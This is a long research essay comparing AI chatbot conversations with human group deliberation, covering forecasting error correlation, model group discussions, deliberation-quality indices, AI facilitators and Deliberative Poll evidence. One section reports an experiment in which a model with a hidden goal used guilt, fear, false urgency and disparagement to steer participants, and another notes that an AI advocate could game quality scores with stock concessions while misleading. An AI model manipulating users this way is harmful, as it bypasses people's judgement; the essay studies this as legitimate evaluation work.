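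A researcher comparing discussion with a chatbot could therefore make discussion appear helpful or unhelpful through the choice of questions, even unintentionally. In the earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, φ was above one half in 63 per cent of cases, which favoured discussion. The safest approach is to test the questions on other people first and include some that favour discussion and some that don't.

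### One model advising many people

A chatbot with millions of users resembles the central person in Becker's unequal networks, except that its users don't influence its answers. Small discussion groups have dominant members too, but different groups have different ones. If one group's loudest member guesses too high and another's too low, averaging the groups' estimates partly cancels their errors. When everyone consults the same model, they are all exposed to the same errors, so averaging is less likely to cancel them.

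People could try to avoid this by consulting different models, but that would only help if the models made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether they do, using 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave a probability for each question. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was about the same after excluding the 27 per cent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

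A standard formula shows how little such models add to one another. If k equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, averaging them removes as much random error as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with r = 0.77 are therefore equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of models grows. Spiro also cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, a very large crowd would be equivalent to five independent people.

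But the comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Everyone forecasting the same question shares the same outcome, and this alone makes their errors correlate. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two people independently pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

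A correlation of 0.77 means that averaging the models' forecasts would remove little error, but it doesn't show that the models think alike. The human figure of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from a different study, so it would be fairer to compare the models with individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions.

The models were also much less accurate than the website's combined human forecast. The best model had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the combined forecast. People who copied these models would probably have made the crowd's forecast worse. These are older models, however, and a more accurate one could improve the crowd's forecast, just as advice of 90 would have improved the estimate in the example with four people. Its remaining mistakes would still affect everyone who followed it.

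Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had already spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human forecast tended to move toward the models' forecasts between that autumn and the following February or later. But it also moved toward the eventual outcome, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no significant movement toward the models (p = 0.36).

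This is weak evidence that the errors did not spread. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the website combines their forecasts with a kind of median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly move. None of the three models existed in early 2023, so forecasters could at most have picked up errors that ChatGPT shared with those models.

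Another of Spiro's comparisons suggests that the models may have learned some of their errors from people. On questions from before ChatGPT, human forecasters and the models tended to overestimate the chances of the same kinds of events, especially in technology. If the models did learn these errors from people, a chatbot might confirm a mistake that someone with a different background would have challenged. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions, so it may be a coincidence.

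Spiro recommends an experiment that randomly assigns some forecasters to use AI. To compare AI with discussion, researchers could let some crowds consult a single model, others a mixture of models, and others talk in small groups, while members of a control crowd work alone. Each crowd yields only one average per question, so thousands of participants split into a handful of crowds would provide few data points. The discussion groups should not all read the same briefing, or its mistakes would spread to every group as a chatbot's would.

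### Groups of different models and groups of copies

Discussions between models also allow a test of diversity that is impossible with people, because a researcher can put three copies of the same model in a group. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) ran this kind of test in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, using three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

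In one study, the models estimated the number of disks in 14 photographs of a jar. In another, they rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers for a talk and rejected the rest. Each model first answered alone. Groups of three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. Afterward, each model answered alone again.

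In both studies, discussion improved the answers of groups with one model from each company. On the jars, their agreed answers were typically off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 2.8 for the average of the same three models' first answers. The models' private answers afterwards were also better than their first ones, so in this case both the individuals and the crowd improved. Discussion also helped more than just showing the models one another's numbers.

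Groups of three copies of one model showed no detectable gain. This result was clearer for the jars than for the papers, because the researchers tested copies on only 20 of the 100 papers. On those 20, the mixed groups' gain was modest (p = 0.02), and copies of Claude showed a smaller gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The papers also had no objectively correct rating, only the human reviewers' verdict.

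In both studies the best single model (Gemini for the jars, Claude for the papers) was more accurate than the mixed groups, even though the results seem to favour diversity. Some of the mixed groups' gain may therefore have come from weaker models learning from a stronger one, which copies of one model can't do because they are all equally good. The researchers point out that nobody knew in advance which model would be best at which task. That is a good reason to use a mixed group for an unfamiliar problem, but a weaker one when someone can test the models first.

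### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a famous claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their theorem is about searching for the best solution to a problem, where two bad solutions do not average into a good one. It is easy to confuse with the error identity, which Page also popularised but which is about averaging estimates.

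In Hong and Page's model, each problem solver improves a solution until they get stuck, and then another member of the team takes over. They assume that no solver can always reach the best solution alone, but that whenever a solution falls short of the best, someone in the population can improve it. They then draw two large teams from a much larger population, one at random and one made up of the best individual performers. If the population is large enough, the members of the second team all work the same way and get stuck in the same places, while the random team almost certainly includes someone who can carry on.

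In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. If the best performers are effectively copies of one imperfect solver, and the random team includes everyone needed to solve the problem, the random team must win. That is weak evidence about real experts, who differ from one another. Hong and Page had also run computer simulations in which random teams won, but Thompson attributed those results to the benefits of randomness in a search rather than to diversity.

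Defenders of the theorem reply that a simple proof can still be useful because it identifies conditions under which choosing the top individual performers is a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random teams in the simulations succeed because their members use different methods, and that random selection is just one way to get such a team. But Grim and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends heavily on the problem. Hong and Page's simulated problems were so random that success on one was a poor predictor of success on the next. Teams of the best performers can win on more orderly problems, where skill carries over.

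Thompson is right that the theorem can't prove that a diverse group of citizens will outperform experts or a chatbot. The copied models in the experiment were unusually close to the theorem's team of identical solvers, although they estimated and rated things rather than searching for a solution. As the theorem would suggest, the copies had nothing to gain from one another, but three copies of Gemini still estimated the jars better than the mixed groups did.

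## Measure the quality of the reasoning

Opinion shifts and error scores measure what people believe after a conversation, but not how they came to believe it. Suppose two people come to support raising the state pension age. One has read about the cost of pensions and heard a bricklayer explain why two more years of work would be hard, and decides that the savings are worth it. The other has heard from a chatbot that only selfish people oppose the change, and feels too guilty to disagree. Their opinions might shift by the same amount, and they might do equally well on a quiz about pensions, but many theorists of deliberation would object to how the second person changed their mind.

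On this view, a comparison between AI and group discussion should examine whether people encountered the reasons against their position, understood them and stayed free to reject what they heard. Researchers can examine this even for questions with no right answer, such as whether later retirement is fair. Good reasoning also helps people revise their views later. Someone who supports a higher pension age because it saves money can reconsider if the savings turn out to be small, while someone who gave in to guilt has no particular reason to look at the figures.

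Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so researchers have to infer it from what people write to one another or from how well people's answers to different questions fit together.

### Scoring what people write

Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) in 2003 to score parliamentary debates. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons. Coders read each contribution and rate several aspects of it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* adapts the index to online chat and uses seven ratings.

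| Rating | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative about the people affected | 2: says something positive about them |
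| Respect for demands | 0: only negative about others' proposals | 2: says something positive about them |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position | 2: seeks common ground on the policy |

Suppose someone writes, "It's a fair point that bricklayers can't work forever. But a higher pension age would free up money for hospitals, which everyone needs, so let's raise it and exempt manual workers." A coder would probably give this the highest scores for engagement, respect for counterarguments and constructive politics. It would score two out of three for level of justification, because it gives one complete reason.

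Coders don't check facts, so the scores would not fall if the writer added the false claim that the average Briton now lives to 110. Adding the phrase "that's a fair point" could also raise the rating for counterarguments from 0 to 3, even if the writer said nothing more about the point. Chatbots produce such phrases easily, so an AI advocate could score well while misleading its listener. A group could raise its average score per message by writing fewer, longer messages.

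Another limitation is that researchers have not established what counts as a high or low score, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*. The DQI can show that one discussion was better than another, but not that either was good enough.

### Checking whether people's views fit together

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, object that the DQI measures good procedure without checking whether people weigh the relevant considerations. They use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which compares people's survey answers before and after a discussion. Each person rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, such as "nuclear waste is dangerous", and ranks several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate two correlations: r, between their ratings of the statements, and q, between their rankings of the policies.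 The index is then

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |r − q| over all pairs)

The maximum score is 1, when people agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about the considerations behind them. Suppose two people's ratings of statements about energy have a correlation of 0.6, but their policy rankings have a correlation of −0.2. The gap is 0.8, so a group of these two would score −0.6. In discussion, they discover that one of them worries much more about nuclear waste. Afterwards the correlations are 0.1 for the statements and 0 for the policies, and the score is 0.8. They still disagree about what to do, but their disagreement now makes sense given what each of them cares about.

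Niemeyer and colleagues applied the DRI to 19 deliberative events and found that it rose in the vast majority. It rose most where organisers had spent time building the group and establishing how members should treat one another. The DRI is unusually suitable for comparing group discussion with chatbot conversations because it needs only survey answers, so researchers could also calculate it for people who had each talked alone with a chatbot.

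But a high DRI doesn't always show good reasoning. If an advocate persuaded everyone to accept the same one-sided considerations and rank the policies the same way, every correlation would be 1, and so would the DRI. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity and slanted expert framing should not normally produce a high DRI, but in this extreme case they would.

Random answers can also score well, because both correlations are then close to zero, so the gap between them is small. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) simulated groups that answered at random and found average scores of about 0.39 for 30 people and 0.68 for 100. The simulations compared two halves of a group, so these figures don't apply directly to comparisons between pairs of people. For pairs who rate 30 statements and rank eight policies at random, a rough calculation gives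 a score of about 0.3.

Veri proposes a correction to the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) that penalises pairs of correlations when both are below 0.2. The formula as printed would raise their scores, but in the reported results they fall close to zero, as intended. The correction hardly changes the scores of real groups. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, the DRI rose from 0.22 to 0.54 without the correction and to 0.52 with it.

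The same discussions can look very different on the DQI and the DRI. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews an experiment in which groups of five AI models discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. On an automated version of the DQI, the models scored 2.94 out of 4, and people at a European Deliberative Poll scored 2.98. But the models' DRI rose by only about 0.03 even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies.

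The models also started with views only about a third as far apart as people's, so they had less to disagree about. In a pilot of 60 discussions, researchers gave the models contrasting perspectives based on real survey answers. The models then started further apart than people do, but their DRI still did not improve. Polite, well-justified messages are therefore weak evidence that a group has worked through its disagreements.

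### Attempted and successful manipulation

Neither index measures whether people stayed free to reject what they heard. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* by separating the harm of bypassing a person's judgement from the harm of the outcome. A chatbot that tries to frighten someone into a bad investment has treated them wrongly even if they ignore it.

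Researchers at Google DeepMind measured both how often a model used manipulative techniques and how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

1. People gave their initial opinion on a policy, a choice between two investments or a choice between two food supplements.
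2. The researchers randomly assigned them to read one-sided information cards or to talk with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option.
3. For some of those who talked with the model, its instructions were to use specific manipulative techniques. For the others, its instructions were not to deceive people or invent information.
4. Everyone gave their opinion again and then decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The charities, petitions and products were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

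A second model checked the replies about public policy for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model writing them had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people changed their beliefs, signed the petition or donated.

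The instruction to manipulate made some difference on other subjects. It made the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences in finance and at reversing them in health. Some techniques may also backfire. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. But the model may have used fear or guilt because people were already resisting.

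So a test that measured only opinion change would have missed most of the difference between the two versions on public policy. But a model that rarely uses these techniques may still be harmful, because the list leaves out the selective use of true facts, which was enough to increase belief in conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments. The 8.8 per cent figure also doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots, because both versions were advocates with a hidden goal.

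The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is more manipulative than people. Members of a discussion group also make each other feel guilty and press each other to conform. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by counting the same eight techniques in transcripts of group discussions, rather than assuming that people don't use them.

Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis, to the capabilities it tracks under its main safety policy (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities the year before.

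### A chat followed by a group discussion

Studies of AI chats and studies of group discussion usually involve different people, but in the reflection experiment that adapted the DQI, some participants did both. Researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT recruited 1,173 Americans and placed them in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid health cover, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

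1. Everyone read a short, neutral briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7.
2. For the next seven minutes, some people talked with a chatbot, some wrote down their thoughts, and some watched a video on an unrelated subject.
3. Everyone rated the policy again.
4. People who had prepared in the same way discussed the policy in groups of three, by text, for ten minutes. They then gave a final rating.

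The chatbot was a discussion partner that asked people to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and write only two or three sentences at a time. The people who wrote down their thoughts answered similar questions without any help.

Groups that had talked with the chatbot had modestly better discussions than groups that had watched the video. On the sum of the seven ratings, they averaged 0.23 points higher, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups also did better than the writing groups (d = 0.27), which scored about the same as the video groups.

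The improvement was larger (d = 0.38) in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. The 88 groups without initial disagreement showed no detectable improvement, though with so few groups the estimate is imprecise. Before the discussion, the chatbot's users also reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions. Most of these differences had disappeared by the end, perhaps because people in every condition had by then met real opponents.

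Google's Gemma 4 both talked with participants and rated their discussions, so it may have given higher scores to habits of argument that people had picked up from it. As a check, the researchers had people rate 108 of the messages. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the model's, but the correlation for respect for groups was only 0.05, partly because most messages received the same middle score. The researchers name respect for groups as one of the ratings behind the gains in groups with disagreement, so that part of their explanation is doubtful.

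The chatbot made little difference to how far people's opinions moved in total, but it changed when they moved.

| Preparation | Movement during preparation | Movement during discussion | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The two stages add up to more than the total because some people moved one way and then back. The chatbot seems to have brought forward some of the rethinking that would otherwise have happened in the group.

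This allows a rare comparison between a chat and a group discussion, with randomly assigned people rating the same policies on the same scale. The chat moved people 0.42 points, while the discussion moved those who had only watched a video 0.70 points. But the video viewers had already moved 0.24 points before the discussion, presumably because they answered inconsistently. Every group had the discussion, so we can't tell how much of the 0.70 points also came from inconsistent answers.

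The order of the stages also prevents a clean comparison. The discussion always came second, so people who had used the chatbot had already reconsidered their views when it began, and nobody talked with the chatbot after meeting real opponents. If some groups had held their discussion first, the chat might have moved people much less than 0.42 points. The chatbot was also unusually restrained, because it could not search for facts and had instructions not to persuade, whereas group members could argue as they liked.

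### AI as a facilitator

AI can also take part during a discussion. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with a hidden-profile task, in which group members must share what each alone knows. In each of 138 groups, three people had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. For each candidate, everyone saw the same four ratings, and each person also saw two that the others could not.

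Some groups had an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. The facilitator knew the candidates' ratings only from what people wrote in the chat, so it could not give them the answer. In one version it wrote to the whole group, and in another to each member privately.

Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) chose the best candidate, about as many as if each group had picked one of the three candidates at random. With either version of the facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) did. With the shared facilitator, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI.

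A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last dissenter. Reporting how many individual members voted correctly would help show how much of the improvement came from this.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), was less encouraging. In it, 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator led members to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the decisions. Córdova and colleagues think their facilitator's three kinds of intervention may explain the difference. Their own task may also have been easier, because each of the three members had information pointing to a different candidate, so one of them favoured the right candidate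 from the start. Until someone tests both facilitators on the same task, it is unclear how much the improvement depends on the task.

### Finding agreement or adding disagreement

Political questions rarely have a best answer, so AI systems for political discussion are often built to help people find common ground. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. It writes a statement meant to express a group's shared view, the members rate it, and the system revises it. People preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

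Flechtner doesn't dispute this result but argues that it has two possible explanations. Members may have understood one another's reasons and moved closer together, or the AI may have found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. For example, both sides of the pension debate could endorse "a fair system that people can afford" without learning anything about each other. Measuring the DRI before and after the process could help distinguish these explanations.

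A small Dutch study suggests that seeking common ground can also be risky when most of a group already agrees. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared two AI systems in discussions of offshore wind power and compulsory home energy improvements. One summarised what members agreed on and suggested compromises. The other used profiles based on a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to look for a viewpoint that nobody in the group had expressed, and presented evidence-based arguments for it.

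Two of the four groups using the system that sought common ground became more extreme in the direction they already leaned. One of these began with three of its four members against the policy, so a summary of their common ground may largely have repeated their objections. Most groups using the system that added missing viewpoints became more moderate. Their members also said they had learned more and understood other opinions better, though they did not report more respect or empathy for people who held those opinions.

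Only 16 students took part, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The study also had no groups without AI, so the groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway. Still, it shows why a facilitator shouldn't be judged on agreement alone. The DQI also favors agreement, because its rating for constructive politics rewards seeking common ground but not raising an objection that everyone else has missed.

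### AI inside a group or in place of one

Comparing groups with and without AI has practical advantages over comparing a group to a private AI chat. Both conditions have the same number of people, the same task and the same time, so the AI is the main difference between them. When the AI writes to the whole group, other members can also correct it. Someone organising a citizens' assembly is also more likely to be deciding whether to add an AI facilitator than whether to replace the assembly with chatbots.

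But this comparison doesn't show what happens to people who ask a chatbot about politics instead of talking to anyone else. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator could help a group without knowing anything about the candidates, because the members supplied the facts. A model that facilitates well could still be a poor sole adviser, because a person alone with a chatbot also depends on it for the facts and has nobody else in the conversation to notice what it leaves out.

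A group discussion that includes an AI is a useful third condition, but it can't replace the comparison between a private AI chat and a discussion among people. An experiment with all three could show whether a chatbot's influence changes when other people are present. The AI would need the same instructions in both settings, because comparing a neutral facilitator in a group with an advocate in a private chat would mix the effect of its role with the effect of the setting.

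### Good discussions with wrong conclusions

A group can be respectful, give reasons and reach agreement, and still be wrong. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used AI agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed Wason's card puzzle. Each agent started from one participant's initial answer. The AI groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. When Shao altered the puzzle so that the models could not rely on a memorised answer, the groups using a reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

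Shao measured agreement rather than the quality of the discussion, but the same objection applies to the DQI, which gives full marks to a well-presented falsehood. Researchers can reduce this problem by fact-checking the reasons people give and, when a question has a known answer, reporting accuracy alongside the quality scores.

Defenders of these measures can reply that no process guarantees the right result. Fair trials sometimes convict innocent people, but that doesn't persuade us that courts should stop hearing the defence. Still, we keep fair trials partly because we think they convict fewer innocent people than unfair trials would. If better discussions were no more accurate than worse ones, it would be harder to argue that their quality mattered for any reason other than courtesy.

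Researchers could test this with the transcripts from Córdova and colleagues' experiment, which cover 138 discussions of a question with a known answer. They could score each discussion with the DQI and check whether the groups with higher scores chose the right candidate more often. If they didn't, a high score for a discussion about pensions, where nobody can check the conclusion, would be much less reassuring.

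## Is human group discussion good enough to be the standard?

Only some ways of judging AI influence depend on human discussion being good. A researcher who measures persuasive effect or factual accuracy can usefully compare a chatbot with a discussion group even if the group does badly. But comparing a chatbot's effects with those of Deliberative Polls makes sense only if people in the polls change their minds for good reasons. If they mostly conform or follow whoever talks most, a chatbot would deserve no credit for moving people the same way.

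### The evidence from Dallas

The best-known evidence in favour of Deliberative Polls comes from the 2019 event in Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of its 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 per cent of Republicans and 15 per cent of Democrats started at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. By the end of the weekend, the parties' averages had moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The researchers count 20 of the changes as significant after comparison with the control group. Those 20 include a proposal on a trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour.

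The table gives average support on a 0–10 scale for some of the 26 proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership (trade) | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
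| Give every newborn a government bond ("baby bonds") | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Republicans moved left on immigration, while Democrats moved right on expensive economic proposals, partly because they worried about the national debt. A briefing or moderators with a consistent political slant would not easily produce both shifts. More than 90 per cent of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

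People who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. They had no room to move the other way, and some would have given a milder answer the second time anyway, so comparison with the control group is essential. The movement remained significant on all 26 proposals after that comparison.

The participants also came to dislike each other's parties less. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

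Fishkin and colleagues use a distinction from the psychologist Ziva Kunda to explain why talking across party lines did not make things worse, contrary to what some theories predict. People sometimes reason toward the conclusion they want, accepting arguments for their own side and looking for flaws in the rest. But they try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgement to others. The researchers think a Deliberative Poll encourages the second kind, because members have to discuss both sides and agree on questions for the experts. Balanced briefings make sure that both sides come up, random assignment puts people who disagree in the same room, and confidential questionnaires let them keep an unpopular opinion.

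This is a plausible account of the Dallas results, but the experiment tested all parts of the design together, so it can't show that accuracy motivated people or which part mattered most.

### Opinions faded, but votes differed

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the Dallas participants and the control group through the 2020 election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the event, participants' scores had moved much of the way back toward their starting points, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect relative to the control group.

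Voting intentions, however, differed greatly. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their own political opinions were worth hearing, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress.

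Greater interest in politics could explain why someone would vote, but it is a weaker explanation for why they would choose Biden after their policy opinions had largely reverted. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics in Dallas might also have already differed from the control group. The researchers checked for this and found no significant difference on five of seven questions about political knowledge, and almost none in how people regarded those who strongly disagreed with them. They also used a model fitted to the control group to predict each participant's vote. The predictions were good for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those with moderately liberal scores. These checks make a pre-existing difference less likely but don't rule it out.

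Other shifts partly last. After the 2022 Deliberative Poll on electoral reform, Republican support for letting people register to vote online rose from 30 to 48 per cent, and it was still 38 per cent three months later.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading does not matter if the purpose is to advise a government, because the useful opinion is the one people hold while the arguments are fresh, before they return to their usual friends and news sources. That seems right, but it applies to chatbots too. The AI's persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests also faded, so we can't use durability to judge which kind of influence was better.

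### When discussion makes people more extreme

A smaller experiment in Colorado had a very different result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people discuss civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming in groups. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

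Psychologists call this group polarisation, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the experimenters, has described it as a law. The term means that a single group moves further in the direction it already leaned. It doesn't mean that two parties move apart, though both happened in Colorado. Sunstein offers two explanations.

One reason discussion can make a group more convinced of the view it already leans toward is that its members know more arguments for that view than against it. Suppose six people lean toward a carbon tax, and each knows three arguments for it and one against. If they all know different arguments, the group can share 18 for the tax and six against. Each person started with two more arguments for the tax than against it and ends with 12 more, so they could weigh every argument fairly and still become more convinced. If three of the six instead opposed the tax, and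 each knew three arguments against it and one for it, the group would have 12 on each side.

The other explanation is social comparison. People want others in the group to think well of them, so someone who finds that everyone else supports the tax may come to support it a little more strongly. Anyone with doubts may keep quiet, which makes the group look more united than it is.

Becoming more extreme is not always a mistake. As the political scientist Marina Lindell notes, people usually see moderation as the desirable result of deliberation, but a group might move away from the middle for good reasons it heard in discussion. Liberals and conservatives who discussed civil unions, for example, might each have worked out what their own values implied.

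This defence is weaker for factual questions, such as those about global warming, because two groups can't both get closer to the truth by moving in opposite directions. It also doesn't make like-minded discussion a good standard for AI. Someone from Boulder and someone from Colorado Springs would need opposite standards, and a chatbot could meet both by telling each of them more of what they already believed.

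### Whose voice counts

The political theorist Lynn Sanders raised a different objection in the 1990s, that giving everyone a chance to speak does not guarantee them a fair hearing. Listeners tend to give more weight to people who are confident, educated and used to being in charge, even when others have equally good arguments. A group could then move toward the opinions of its most privileged members while appearing to settle the matter by reason.

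Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker's *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012) tested whether the rules of a discussion affect this kind of inequality. The researchers randomly assigned people at two American sites to groups of five, varying the number of women in each group and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously (SSRC, *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*).

Overall, women spoke less than men and had less authority in the group. But the gap disappeared when a group had few women and needed a unanimous decision, or when it had many women and decided by majority. A likely reason is that one woman among four men can block a unanimous decision, so the others have to deal with her objections, whereas under majority rule they can outvote her.

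From the same research programme, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant's *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* found that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, the interruptions women faced were more often hostile than supportive. These women then became less influential in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. When the group had to decide unanimously or included more women, supportive interruptions outnumbered hostile ones.

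These experiments support Sanders's concern, but they also show that unequal participation is not inevitable. Changing only the voting rule can change whose arguments carry weight, so it is hard to speak of a single effect of group discussion. A private chat avoids unequal participation because nobody else is there to interrupt, but it also excludes people whose experience the listener might have needed to hear about.

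### Looking for these faults in Deliberative Polls

Deliberative Polls differ from both sets of experiments because participants take no vote and moderators try to bring in quieter members. Researchers who work on the polls, including Fishkin, therefore checked whether the same faults appear there. They used data from 21 polls, with 372 small groups and 139 issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

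They looked for three distortions. In homogenisation, a group's opinions become less spread out. In polarisation, its average moves toward the nearer end of the scale. In domination, its average moves toward the initial opinion of its advantaged members (men, the better educated or those with higher incomes). If group members mainly sought approval or deferred to status, all three should be common and strong. If they mainly weighed arguments, each should occur about half the time.

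| Distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average change on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | Spread fell by 1.3 points |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | Average moved 2.2 points toward the middle |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | Between 0.8 points toward the advantaged and 1.5 away |

These changes are tiny, even though people's opinions did shift. Individuals moved by about 20 points on average, and the typical net change across a whole sample was about 9 points. In Deliberative Polls where researchers measured speaking time, advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time.

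This is strong evidence against the claim that discussion always distorts opinion, but weaker evidence that participants reasoned well, because random changes would also go each way about half the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the sizeable net changes, but a slanted briefing could. If every group read the same misleading figures, groups on both sides of an issue might move in the same direction. Some would then polarise and others would moderate, so the averages would stay near zero.

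The method also slightly understates polarisation. Some groups start on one side of the midpoint partly because a few members happened to answer unusually high or low that day. When those members answer more typically the second time, the group appears to moderate. Correcting for this might remove some of the 2.2 points, but it could hardly reveal anything like the Colorado result.

### Composition and moderation

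The Colorado and Deliberative Poll results can be reconciled by looking at the arguments available to each group. The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, so their members mostly had arguments for one side to share. A Deliberative Poll randomly assigns a random sample of people to groups, so a group usually includes people who disagree. Even if a group happens to lean heavily one way, the briefing and the experts supply arguments that its members lack. In the carbon tax example, a briefing with ten new arguments on each side would change the pool from 18 arguments for the tax and six against to 28 for and 16 against. There would still be 12 more arguments for the tax, but the pool would be much less lopsided.

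Confidential answers and the absence of a vote should also weaken social comparison. Many other kinds of citizens' panel ask members to agree on a recommendation, so their members converge partly because the organisers asked them to.

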